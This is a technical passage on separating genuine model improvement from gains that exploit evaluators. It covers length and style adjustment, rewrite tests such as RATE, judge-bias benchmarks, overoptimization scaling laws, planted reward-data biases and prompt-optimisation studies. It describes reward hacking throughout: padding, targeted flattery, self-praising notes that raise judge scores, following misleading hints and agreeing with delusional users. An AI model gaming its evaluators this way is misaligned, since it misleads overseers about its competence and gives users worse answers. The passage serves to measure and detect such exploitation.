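Arena's newest correction mostly checks for factual errors directly instead of treating style as a warning sign. Visitors have been able to switch on this factuality adjustment since July 2026. Arena says on its site that an automated system takes a random sample of comparisons, splits each answer into separate claims, and keeps the objective ones that can be checked on the web. AI agents then search for evidence and estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena calibrates these probabilities against a set of verified claims.

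The answer whose claims have the higher average probability wins a second, factual contest, by a margin that depends on the size of the difference. If only one answer makes checkable claims, the contest is a tie when those claims hold up and a loss for that answer when they don't. Arena then looks for the single set of ratings that minimises

(1 − w) × misfit to the human votes + w × misfit to the factual contests,

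apart from a small technical penalty. The weight w is 25%.

Arena has checked more than two million claims this way, and 87% of those from ordinary chat were true. Across models, human preference had only a weak positive correlation with factuality. As the weight on factuality increases, OpenAI's GPT models and SpaceXAI's Grok models rise or stay level, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fall or stay level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fall sharply. In 2024, the style adjustment moved Claude models up. The models have changed since then, but the contrast illustrates that plain presentation and accuracy are separate qualities.

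The approach has a clear advantage over style adjustment in that it doesn't penalize a long answer if its claims are true. But it measures only one part of competence. An answer with ten claims, nine of them true, loses the factual comparison to an answer with a single true claim, even if the user needed all nine. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) calls the checking "very pedantic" and cites this as a reason not to raise the weight to 100%.

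The weight is therefore a decision about what a good ranking should reward, and the blended rating does not estimate how much of a gain is real. To judge that, an analyst would do better to compare the two versions on votes alone and on factuality alone. If the new version gains 40 points on votes and none on factuality, greater accuracy probably did not produce the gain, though more complete answers might have.

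### Removing too much and too little

A new version of a model can gain votes along several paths:

- new version → useful content → rating
- new version → useful content → longer answer → rating
- new version → padding → longer answer → rating
- new version → confident wording → rating

Length is a *mediator*, a variable through which the change in the model affects the rating. Useful content is a *confounder* of the relationship between length and rating, because it increases both. Li and colleagues call length itself a confounder, but Dubois and colleagues' term, mediator, fits better because the model determines how long its answers are.

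In May 2026, Arena found that voters in one type of comparison favoured the answer on the left, and it added position to its regression. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a ranking that adjusts for loading time. Neither position nor loading speed makes an answer better, so these adjustments remove little credit for competence. But adjusting for length can remove credit for part of what the model did well.

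Compar:IA's votes suggest that longer answers often contain more useful content. One standard deviation of extra length went with 45% higher odds of winning among answers shorter than the median, but only 6% higher odds among longer answers. This would fit with short answers often leaving out something the user needs. A single length coefficient for all answers hides this difference.

To see how the errors arise, suppose raters add 10 rating points for every extra 100 tokens, whatever they contain, and 20 more if the tokens are useful. Across all the votes, half of the extra text is useful. A regression that includes length but not content would therefore estimate 10 + ½ × 20, or 20 points per 100 tokens. Confident wording adds another 20 points, but nobody has measured it.

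| Change in the new version | Rated gain | Points due to useful content | Adjusted gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens of useful content | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| 200 tokens of padding | 20 | 0 | −20 |
| Confident wording, same length | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 200 useful tokens and confident wording | 80 | 40 | 40 |

For the version with useful content, the adjustment removes half of the real improvement along with the bias. It rates the padded version below the old one, although the answers are no less correct, because it also deducts points for useful content that the padded version never added. It does not remove the gain from confident wording. The adjusted figure for the last version is exactly right, but only because two errors cancel. The real gain in competence can therefore be larger or smaller than the adjusted gain.

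One model in *RSI Arena* shows how hard real cases are to interpret. The agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash first trained a model whose median answer had 61 tokens. After the agent received the votes, the median rose to 508. The model's gap to a fixed reference model narrowed by 305 points in the raw ratings and by 172 after style adjustment. These figures are rough because the two rounds had different opponents and coefficients.

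The 133 points that the adjustment removed may include some real improvement. A fifth of the model's earlier answers were shorter than 150 characters, so some of the added text was probably what users had been missing. But the model's median progress on 12 capability tests, measured as a share of the distance from the base model to the reference, rose by only 4 percentage points, so some of the remaining 172 points may come from features that the regression left out. In Compar:IA, for example, varied vocabulary, which Arena's style adjustment does not include, predicted votes more strongly than either bold text or length.

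If the analyst has reference scores for the answers, adding them to the regression helps separate the effect of length from that of content. In the constructed example, a variable for useful content would reduce the length coefficient from 20 points to 10. Without such scores, the analyst cannot tell from the votes whether raters are rewarding length or the content that tends to come with it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that "our analysis is still observational", and give the example of an answer that reasons step by step, which makes it longer and may also make it better. They planned randomised trials as a follow-up, and Zilinskas and colleagues likewise ask arenas to randomly vary the formatting of otherwise identical answers.

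Randomisation would break the link between length and content. If a coin toss decides which answers are padded, longer answers are no more useful on average than shorter ones, so the difference in votes measures the raters' preference for length alone, which is 10 points per 100 tokens. Subtracting 20 points for 200 tokens then gives the right result for both the useful version (40) and the padded one (0). The version with confident wording would still keep its 20 points unless the wording was varied too.

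## Rewriting answers so that one feature changes

A rewrite test is an experiment in which an evaluator rates two versions of the same answer that should differ in only one feature. Anything the versions share, including the quality of the advice, cannot explain a difference in their ratings.

For the dough question, one version might say that water just off the boil kills yeast and that lukewarm water would have worked. The other might say the same but first restate the question, add that many bakers have this problem, and end with a summary. The analyst first defines the feature precisely enough to measure it, here as words that add no information. A person or a language model then writes a second version of each of a few hundred answers of the kind the evaluator normally sees. Someone who has not seen the ratings checks that both versions make the same claims and would lead the user to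 do the same thing. The evaluator then scores both versions without knowing which is the original. The average difference in score is the effect of the feature on that evaluator.

The check on substance is easy to neglect, but language models make mistakes when they rewrite. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to make negative film reviews positive and change nothing else. One reviewer had written that, out of kindness, they gave a film two points instead of one. The rewrite kept that sentence and then called the film the best. When a text was a question, GPT-4o often answered it instead of rewriting it. Reading a few dozen rewrites will catch such mistakes.

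### From an effect to a share of the gain

The effect of a feature becomes a share of a rated gain when the analyst multiplies it by how much the feature changed between versions:

share of the gain = (effect per unit × change in the feature) / rated gain.

The feature's effect and the performance gain have to be measured on the same scale. For a reward model, that scale is the model's own score. For a win rate p, it is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), because log-odds, unlike percentages, add up in the Bradley-Terry model.

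In the style adjustment example, the new version wins 58% of comparisons (0.323 in log-odds) with answers of 500 tokens against the old version's 300. The adjustment attributed about three quarters of this gain to length. An analyst could test this by padding the old version's answers to 500 tokens without adding information. If raters prefer the padded answers to the originals 53% of the time (0.12 in log-odds), length accounts for 0.12 / 0.323, or 37%, of the gain. The other 63% may come from better content or a style feature that nobody tested.

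This calculation assumes that raters reward length equally whether the added text is padding or useful. If padding bores them but long, substantial answers impress them, the test understates the role of length. The calculation also assumes that every extra 100 tokens has the same effect, and that this effect does not depend on other features. If long answers do well mainly when they also have headings, separate tests of length and headings will both count the same part of the gain, and the shares can add up to more than 100%. The raters and questions must also resemble those behind the original gain. The 37% counts as exploitation only if the standard of competence gives no credit for length as such.

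The result can also depend on which answers the analyst rewrites. Suppose trimming the new version's answers to 300 tokens, with no loss of information, makes them lose 45 to 55 against the untrimmed ones. That is an effect of 0.20, or 62% of the gain. Reber and colleagues distinguished the effect on answers that already have a feature from the effect on those that lack it, and found that the two can differ substantially. Reporting both figures requires only a second set of rewrites.

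Chance can make the estimated share very imprecise. With 1,000 comparisons, the 53% has a margin of about three points either way, so the share could be anything from zero to about 76%. With 10,000 comparisons, the range narrows to between 25% and 50%, even before allowing for error in the original 58%. Reward models and AI judges can score that many pairs cheaply, but human ratings on this scale are rarely affordable. The rewriting is also cheap. Reber and colleagues paid roughly $60 to have 25,000 film reviews rewritten twice.

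### Why one rewrite is not enough

A language model asked to change one feature of an answer also tends to correct typos, smooth the tone and improve the layout, even when told to change nothing else. Comparing the original with the rewrite therefore mixes the effect of these edits with the effect of the feature.

To demonstrate this, Reber and colleagues chose a feature that should not affect a film review's score: whether it starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that started with one. A reward model gave −7.6 to a review that began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". GPT-4o cut the first two words so that the review started with a consonant, but it also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Subtracting the rewrite's score from the original's gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, as if starting with a vowel lowered the score by two points.

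The Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator (RATE) has the model rewrite the text a second time to restore the changed feature, then compares the scores of the two rewrites. GPT-4o put the opening words back without the typos, and the review again scored −5.6. The difference between the two scores is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, which is the right answer.

In general, let R be the evaluator's score. For an answer that already has the feature,

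effect = R(feature removed, then restored) − R(feature removed).

For an answer that lacks it,

effect = R(feature added) − R(feature added, then removed).

RATE averages these differences over all the answers. Both texts in each comparison have been through the rewriter, so the tidying cancels out. As the researchers added more typos in the vowel experiment, the RATE estimate stayed near zero while the single-rewrite estimate became increasingly negative.

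The cancellation assumes that the rewriter's side effects are the same whether it adds or removes the feature, and that they change the score by the same amount whether or not the feature is present. The first assumption is doubtful for length. A model asked to lengthen an answer may add a useful example, then cut it when asked to shorten the answer again. RATE would then count the example's value as an effect of length, so the check on substance is still needed even with two rewrites.

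Even so, the correction can be large. One answer in the study, an informal explanation of video-game controls written without capital letters, scored 0.117 with a reward model. A longer rewrite scored 0.155, and a shortened version of that rewrite scored 0.147. The estimated effect of length is 0.038 if the longer rewrite is compared with the original, but 0.007 if it is compared with the shortened rewrite. The paper prints eight randomly chosen examples for length, and their average effect is 0.019 with the first method and 0.002 with the second. Eight examples are too few for a firm estimate, but they illustrate how much of an apparent preference for length can be a preference for tidy writing.

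Reber and colleagues also compared RATE with the simplest method, which subtracts the average score of naturally short answers from that of naturally long ones. For every reward model they tested, the simple method estimated a much larger effect of length than RATE did. They conclude that length bias in reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive measurement. This conclusion covers only a few reward models, tested on film reviews and forum answers. It concerns how much length raises the models' scores, which is a separate question from whether length raises them more than it raises people's ratings.

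### Comparing evaluators with people

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used RATE to make pairs of answers that differed in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness, with 100 pairs for each feature. Four reward models, three AI judges and three people per pair chose between the versions.

The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, and people preferred it in 33.7%. So a reward model can be fairly close to neutral about length and still overrate long answers, because people disliked the added text. The reward models preferred the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, against 20.9% for people, and the vaguer version in about 61%, again far more often than people did. For lists, the reward models chose the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs, about as often as people did.

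People chose the flattering version in about 50% of pairs, and the reward models chose it about as often, but the AI judges chose it in roughly 75% to 85%. The people had no personal stake in the opinions being flattered.

Reward models can match people's overall preference and still choose differently on individual pairs. On flattery, they disagreed with the majority of raters on 40.6% of pairs. Disagreements in opposite directions largely cancel out in an average, so they may add little to a rated gain at first. But a model in training could learn which questions the reward model gives flattery higher scores on, and flatter only there.

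The results for jargon also show why votes on ordinary answers can mislead. In a sample of the reward models' training data, people chose an answer with jargon over one without it 54.4% of the time. When the answers differed only in jargon, people chose the one with jargon 20.9% of the time. As with length, useful content that accompanies jargon in ordinary answers may explain the difference. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that isolating a feature also makes it more noticeable, which would exaggerate people's dislike of it.

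The human percentages have margins of error of up to ten points. The researchers labelled the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions needed expert knowledge. Vagueness is also hard to treat as a matter of presentation, since the vague version gives the reader less information. The paper's printed instruction for removing structure is a copy of the one for removing flattery. If the researchers actually used that instruction, the result for lists is unreliable.

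### Setting a cue against quality

The benchmark JudgeBiasBench, from *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, tests whether a cue can make a judge choose the worse answer. It starts with pairs in which people have already identified the better answer. For cues in the wording, a language model removes the cue from the better answer and adds it to the worse one. The benchmark then reports

bias sensitivity rate = correct choices that become wrong / choices that were correct before.

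Across 18 judges and up to 12 kinds of cue, the sensitivity rate ranged from 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42.4% for Prometheus 7B, a model trained specifically for judging. For length alone, it ranged from 11.2% to 73.8%. Accuracy on the original pairs predicted robustness poorly. Two reward models were both right about 83% of the time, but one had twice the sensitivity rate of the other.

The rate also counts ordinary inconsistency, because some choices change for reasons unrelated to the cue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed from right to wrong on 384 pairs but from wrong to right on 291, so its accuracy fell only from 83.9% to 81.8%. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed from right to wrong on 1,087 pairs and from wrong to right on 118, and its accuracy fell from 69.1% to 47.6%. The net fall is closer to what a developer needs, because a rated gain also depends on the net number of choices that change.

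The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the rewritten pairs and kept only those where it agreed with the original human choice, to remove pairs in which the rewriting had reversed which answer was better. For length, 291 of 500 pairs remained. This filter probably also removed pairs that Gemini 2.5 Pro misjudged because of the cue, so the benchmark may underestimate how sensitive judges with similar weaknesses are.

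Some cues can be tested without rewriting the answer. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) added short statements to answers but left the answers themselves unchanged, so differences in substance could not explain a change in score. They used nine sets of questions and a scale from 1 to 10. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, the average score was 5.84. Adding a statement that the answer had been "carefully revised and professionally refined" raised it by about 0.8 points, and a model could easily learn to add such a statement.

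The same experiment shows that opposite cues need not have opposite effects. A note saying that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful lowered the score by 1.56 points, but a note saying that 92% had found it helpful also lowered the score, by almost half a point. An analyst who has measured how much a cautious tone lowers scores should therefore not assume that a confident tone raises them by the same amount.

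### Padding and truncation

Longer answers are usually more complete, so an evaluator that prefers them may be responding to completeness rather than length. In 2025, *Judging the Judges* tested five AI judges for both preferences. In 50 pairs, a language model expanded a short answer without adding new facts. In another 25, a program truncated a good answer from about 485 words to about 182, always at the end of a sentence, so that the longer version was more complete.

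The padding score in the table is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one.

| Judge | Padding score | Chose the complete answer over the cut one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

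A judge that chose by length alone would pick the longer answer in both tests, so a high score on the cut answers does not by itself show that a judge rewards completeness. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the complete answers but showed no clear preference for padding, which suggests that they rewarded completeness. Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured both. If it declared no ties, its padding score means that it chose the longer answer in 70% of padded pairs, compared with 100% of the pairs where the extra text was useful. It could apparently recognise useful text, but it also rewarded padding.

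With only 50 padded pairs, each score has a margin of error of up to ±0.28, so the evidence of a bias toward padding is strong only for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Also, in 16 of the 50 pairs, the supposed expansion was shorter than the original. The analysis counted whichever answer was longer, but in those pairs the extra words were not the padding the test called for.

A judge's instructions can matter as much as the choice of judge. When GPT-4o had to reason step by step before choosing, its padding score rose from −0.04 to +0.26. Researchers should not use an effect measured with one set of instructions to explain a gain measured with the same judge under different instructions.

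### Showing that people do not react

Before calling a judge's reaction an error, an analyst may want to show that people do not share it. A human study that finds no significant difference is not enough to show this, because a small study will often miss a real difference.

In *Judging the Judges*, two readers compared formatted and plain versions of answers and chose the formatted one in 57% of 60 verdicts, with a margin of error of 13 percentage points. That result is consistent with no preference, but also with choosing the formatted version 70% of the time.

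An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof. The analyst first decides which effects are too small to matter, for example any preference between 40% and 60%. People count as indifferent only if the whole 90% confidence interval falls inside that range. For the two readers, the interval runs from about 46% to 67%, so the result fails the test. If people really are indifferent, a study needs about 215 independent verdicts to have an 80% chance of passing.

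Showing that a judge reacts more strongly than people do is easier than showing that people are indifferent. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the formatted version in 97% of the same pairs, far above 70%, the highest rate for people consistent with the human results. No test of indifference is needed if people react in the opposite direction from the evaluator, as they did to added length in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues.

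Equivalence testing is also the right way to check that a rewrite has preserved quality. Xu and colleagues had people rate the reworded answers, and report that the rewrites kept their rated quality. Such a check is stronger evidence if it could have detected a small change. On Llama 3.1 8B, a few extra explanatory phrases raised the score by only about 0.16 points. To show that this was a mistake by the judge, a human check would have to rule out a real improvement of the same size. A study that could only rule out changes of half a point would not be sensitive enough.

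### Reversing which answer is longer

In a related test, *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers compare pieces of legal work that Claude Opus 4.6 had written at three levels of quality. The better piece was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons, so the lawyers may have preferred it for its length rather than its quality.

In a follow-up, 12 of the lawyers returned to judge 300 of their earlier pairs with the length difference reversed. The researchers kept the better piece and had Claude write a new, longer version of the weaker one. For example, if the better piece had 1,000 words and the weaker one 600, the new version had about 1,400, making it longer than the better piece by the same 400 words. The better piece had won 70.3% of the original comparisons, but it won 43.7% against the longer versions.

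To estimate the role of length, Yang and colleagues assumed that being longer had helped the best piece exactly as much as being shorter now hurt it, and that nothing else had changed:

win rate before = 50% + Q + L

win rate after = 50% + Q − L.

L is the part of the advantage associated with length, and Q is the rest. Half the difference between the two win rates gives L = 13.3 points, leaving Q = 7.0 points. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage, with a 95% interval from roughly 44% to 94%.

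The researchers say this does not separate length bias from a preference for better work. Claude wrote a new version of the weaker piece instead of padding the original, and with 800 more words it may have covered points that the first version left out. A lawyer who preferred it could have been right. Two more comparisons would help. One would use a new weaker piece of the original length, to measure the effect of rewriting, and the other would pad the original weaker piece without adding analysis.

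The original comparisons also raise a doubt about measuring an effect per word. The lawyers chose the better piece 64.0% of the time when the gap in length was smallest (up to 337 words) and 65.7% when it was largest (962 words or more). They may have noticed which piece was longer without much regard for how much longer it was. If so, dividing the effect of 800 extra words by eight would underestimate the effect of adding 100 words to a new version.

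### Assigning a length before the answer is written

An analyst can also tell the model how long each answer should be. This avoids faulty rewrites because the model writes every answer at the required length from the start.

*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (Han, 2026) used this method to study a side effect of training. Han trained Qwen3.8-27B to give short, plain answers in Korean, which cut the median length from at least 1,329 characters to 152. The trained model also included standard warnings for investors, such as the risk of losing their capital, about 22 percentage points less often. The training might have taught the model to leave out warnings, or the shorter answers might have had no room for them.

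Han assigned answer lengths instead of adjusting for length statistically. Adjustment would have been difficult because the two models' answers differed so much in length that few were comparable, and because the shorter length was itself a result of the training. The gap between the models shrank to between 3 and 5 points at assigned lengths of 400 characters or more, and was undetectable at 200 characters or fewer. Most of the lost warnings seem to have disappeared because the answers were short. A later stage of training that taught the model to give warnings raised their frequency by 60 to 82 points at every assigned length, so the method can also detect changes that length does not explain.

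The study measured warnings rather than ratings, and its design is more useful here than its exact figures, which need caution. Han could not confirm afterwards which version of the model had produced each set of answers. Han's two automatic detectors for warnings also agreed much more closely on text from some versions than from others.

To estimate how much of a rated gain depends on length, a developer could pick 150, 300 or 500 tokens at random for each question, ask both versions for an answer of that length, and have raters compare the two. Suppose the new version normally wins 58% of comparisons but wins only 52% when both are asked for the same length. In log-odds, the gain falls from 0.323 to 0.080, a drop of about 75%.

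That 75% includes both the raters' preference for length and the value of what the new version added in the extra space. The padding test isolates the first part, which was 37% in the earlier example. The remaining 38% would then come from content that needed the space, and most of it may be real improvement. The subtraction works only if both versions keep to the assigned lengths and neither writes unusually badly when it has to be brief. The developer can check the first condition by counting tokens and the second by scoring the short answers against a reference measure.

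## Retraining with one part of the reward changed

A developer who controls a model's training can retrain the new version with one part of the reward changed and see how much of the rated gain remains. Researchers call this kind of experiment an *ablation*. If raters seem to overrate lists, for example, the developer removes the preference for lists from the reward and keeps everything else the same.

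The developer keeps the starting model, the prompts, the number of training steps and the settings of the learning algorithm the same, then compares the retrained model with the original new version on the rating, a reference measure and the main style features. Training involves chance, so two runs with the same reward produce somewhat different models. Suppose three runs with the original reward raise the win rate by 6, 8 and 10 points, and three with the changed reward raise it by 5, 7 and 9. The averages differ by one point, but runs with the same reward differ by up to four, so the change in the reward may have had no effect.

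| Change to the training | What the comparison estimates |
|---|---|
| Reward only the suspected feature | How large a gain the feature can produce without any other reward |
| Penalise the feature or remove it from the reward | How large a gain training produces when the feature no longer pays |
| Replace the proxy reward with a better measure | How much competence the same training could have produced |
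| Optimise harder or more gently | Whether ratings keep rising after competence has stopped |
| Add a known bias to the data | How readily training picks up such a bias |

Wen and colleagues replaced the proxy reward when they trained a control on true correctness. The other designs each have their own literature.

### Optimising harder against the same reward

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton is the classic study of optimisation pressure. Paying people to rate answers at every level of pressure would have cost too much, so the study used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

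They measured pressure by the KL divergence between the optimised model's answers and the starting model's. For best-of-n, this is ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gain in gold score closely follows

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d).

Here α describes how steeply the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly the curve bends downwards. Both depend on the proxy reward model. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, keeping the best of 16 answers raises the gold score by 0.99. The gain peaks at 1.25 when d = α/(2β), which corresponds to keeping the best of about 1,400 answers. With 60,000 answers, the gain falls to 1.16. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

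The proxy score kept rising after the gold score had started to fall. Gao and colleagues treated this difference, which is similar to Wahi's proxy gap, as a sign of how far the model had exploited the proxy. Larger proxy reward models and more training data both led to higher gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned very little.

It is tempting to think that exploitation begins at the peak, but it can begin much earlier. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus an independent random error, and both follow a normal distribution. Among answers selected for a high proxy score, the expected gold gain is

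proxy gain × variance of gold score / (variance of gold score + variance of error).

If the two variances are equal, only half of the proxy gain is real, even though the gold score never falls. A fall requires an additional cause, such as a reward model that learned to score longer answers higher from examples of moderate length, and then scores answers far longer than any it was trained on.

A developer can also vary the pressure by changing the penalty on drift from the starting model. In these experiments, the gold score at a given distance from the starting model was the same whatever the penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping the training early. It raised only the proxy score at that distance. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds, a developer can get much the same information from a single run by saving copies of the model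 along the way and rating each one.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the curves to methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 are used as the gold score. Adding a length correction to training did not reduce the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

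Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much pressure a given amount of data can support. In a simplified mathematical model, they proved that the best achievable true gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. They then tested the dependence on M with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and best-of-n up to 8,192. With noise-free labels, the formula explained at least 97% of the variation in the peak gold gain, though for the smallest proxies ln M without the square root did nearly as well. If the gain were exactly proportional to √ln M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%. Once K exceeds what the data supports, further optimisation can still raise the proxy score, but it has no more real improvement to find.

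The weakness of all these curves is that the gold score comes from another AI model. If that model has learned people's tendency to overrate long answers, extra length appears in the curves as true improvement. To apply the method to a real gain, a developer needs a reference measure, such as accuracy, in place of the gold model. Suppose accuracy rises from 50% to 53% in the first half of training and then stays there, while the win rate rises from 55% to 58% in the second half. Something other than accuracy must then explain the three-point rise in the win rate.

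### Rewarding only length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tested how much of RLHF's benefit a reward for length alone could reproduce. They used three sets of preference data: human judgments of answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack) and artificially generated dialogues (RLCD). For each set, they trained a model with seven billion parameters in the ordinary way, using a learned reward model. They then trained a second one with the reward

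1 − |length / target length − 1|.

With a target of 156 tokens, a 100-token answer gets a reward of 0.64 and a 156-token answer gets 1, regardless of content. For comparison, the researchers also sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest. The table shows each method's win rate against the starting model, with mean length in tokens in brackets.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
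|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% (100) | 50% (203) | 50% (59) |
| Learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Longest of eight answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned reward model on all three. With 500 test prompts for each, the margin of error is around four points, so the small differences between the two rewards could be due to chance.

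This does not show that the whole gain was exploitation. AI models simulating human annotators decided the winners, and Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that these judges may favour longer answers. But on WebGPT and RLCD, choosing the longest of eight answers gave longer answers than length-only training did, and these won only about half the time. Length-only training must therefore have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty on drift kept the model from padding its answers with repetitive text, so it learned to be more descriptive instead. Without that penalty, the RLCD model's answers grew to 163 tokens and its win rate dropped to 51%.

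The researchers also tried to remove length from the reward. When they penalized length directly, training on WebGPT and Stack did not raise the reward at all. They also balanced the preference data so that longer answers were preferred no more often than shorter ones. On WebGPT, this removed the reward model's preference for length but lowered its accuracy in predicting human choices from 61.5% to 52.6%, where guessing gives 50%. The reward model had apparently learned little from those data besides a preference for length, although balancing may have left it fewer examples to learn from.

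### Planting a bias in the data

A developer can also add a bias on purpose instead of removing a suspected one. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) studied preferences for lists, links, bold text and emoji. They found that biasing less than 1% of the training data was enough to give a reward model a significant preference for a format. Best-of-n and iterative DPO then easily exploited this preference, because changing an answer's format is usually easier than improving its quality.

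Planting a bias is a good way to test the other procedures. For example, a developer might take a set of 38,000 comparisons, add 300 in which the answer with emoji wins, train a model on the result, and give the model to the team that audits ratings. If the team misses the planted bias, its failure to find other biases is weak evidence that there are none.

The result also complicates ablations that delete suspicious data. If 5% of 10,000 comparisons favour emoji for no good reason, and a filter removes 90% of those, 50 are left among 9,550. That share, about 0.5%, may still be enough to teach the preference, so a gain that persists after filtering may still depend on emoji.

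### Deleting the exploit from a prompt

*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) separates real gains from gains that exploit the evaluator by using prompt optimisation, which stores what a model has learned in readable instructions. Ordinary training stores it in billions of numbers, where nobody can simply delete the part that exploits the evaluator.

In Biddulph and Carroll's method, one model works through a batch of tasks with a set of instructions. A second model reads the answers and their rewards and proposes better instructions, which are kept if the reward rises. They built three tasks, each with a deliberately flawed proxy reward, and measured both the proxy reward and a true reward. In one task, half the multiple-choice questions contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and following the hint raised the proxy reward. In another, agreeing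 with delusional beliefs raised the proxy reward, but only when the user's history showed that they trusted AI. In the last, the model had to criticise its own word puzzle solution, and an AI grader gave the solution a lower score when it read the criticism.

Optimising the instructions generally lowered the true reward, and the instructions that led to frequent exploitation often described the exploit openly. When another AI model deleted only the passages describing exploits, the proxy reward fell and the true reward rose.

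The fall in proxy reward is an estimate of how much the exploit contributed. If optimisation raises the proxy reward from 0.50 to 0.80 and deletion brings it down to 0.60, the exploit contributed two thirds of the gain. Wahi could have run the same test on the system whose instructions made every explanation open with a stock preamble, by deleting that instruction and having the judge rescore the explanations.

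Biddulph and Carroll made the task easier than it would be in practice. They told the deleting model which exploit to look for, and in most experiments they explicitly asked the optimising model to find exploits. The instructions can also omit a bad habit the model already has, and in rare cases they produced an exploit without describing it. Biddulph and Carroll used only one model to carry out the tasks, and in two of the three tasks no set of instructions fully matched the reward that reinforcement learning achieved. The method is therefore better at showing what a reward encourages than at dividing a gain from ordinary training into real improvement and exploitation.

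### What a length penalty changed besides length

A model that can no longer earn reward through length may look for another source. *Reward Bias Substitution*, published in May 2026 by Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, is the most detailed study of this problem. Its central experiment trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, with the reward

reward model's score − λ × tokens / 100.

The researchers used λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four runs for each value. They tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and TriviaQA, a set of factual questions that the model answers in its own words. For TriviaQA, the model also stated how likely its answer was to be correct.

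To see whether the stated confidence was informative, they calculated its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the model was more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means confidence separates correct from wrong answers perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

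| | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended. But at λ = 8, the model was much less accurate on TriviaQA, slightly more confident, and worse at distinguishing its correct answers from its wrong ones. Training without the penalty caused none of these problems, and checking only length and MMLU would not have revealed them.

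Lamparth and colleagues attribute the result to the reward model favouring confident answers. Earlier studies found that reward models give higher scores to confident answers and can penalise correct answers that hedge. Hedging also makes answers longer, so a length penalty discourages it further. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test whether their reward model gave higher scores to the more confident answers in this experiment. The rise in confidence is also much smaller than the 15-point fall in accuracy, so the main change was that the model was wrong more often without becoming less confident.

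The effect also depends on the size of the penalty. Ordinary training had lengthened the answers by only 12 tokens, from 192 to 204. The penalty at λ = 4 roughly reversed this increase, and the changes in accuracy and confidence at that level could be due to chance. The clear damage appeared at λ = 8, which made the answers considerably shorter than the starting model's. Even at that level, the estimate of TriviaQA accuracy is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.29 to 0.52.

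The reported calibration error at λ = 8 suggests that some answers may have been missing or unreadable. This error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy among answers of similar confidence, is 0.41. If all the figures covered the same answers, it would be at least as large as the overall gap between confidence and accuracy, which is 0.84 − 0.41 = 0.43. The researchers think it unlikely that the penalty made the model refuse more questions, but they did not measure refusals.

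The experiment covers one small model, one reward model and one set of training prompts. It includes no human ratings, and reward scores under different penalties are not comparable, so it cannot measure how much of a rated gain the penalty would have removed. But it does show that penalizing one feature can lower competence in ways a standard test does not detect.

### Telling a correction from a substitution

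Lamparth and colleagues sort the possible results of a correction by whether true performance improved and whether the average of any other *spurious* feature changed. A spurious feature is one that raises the reward without making answers better.

| True performance | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changed |
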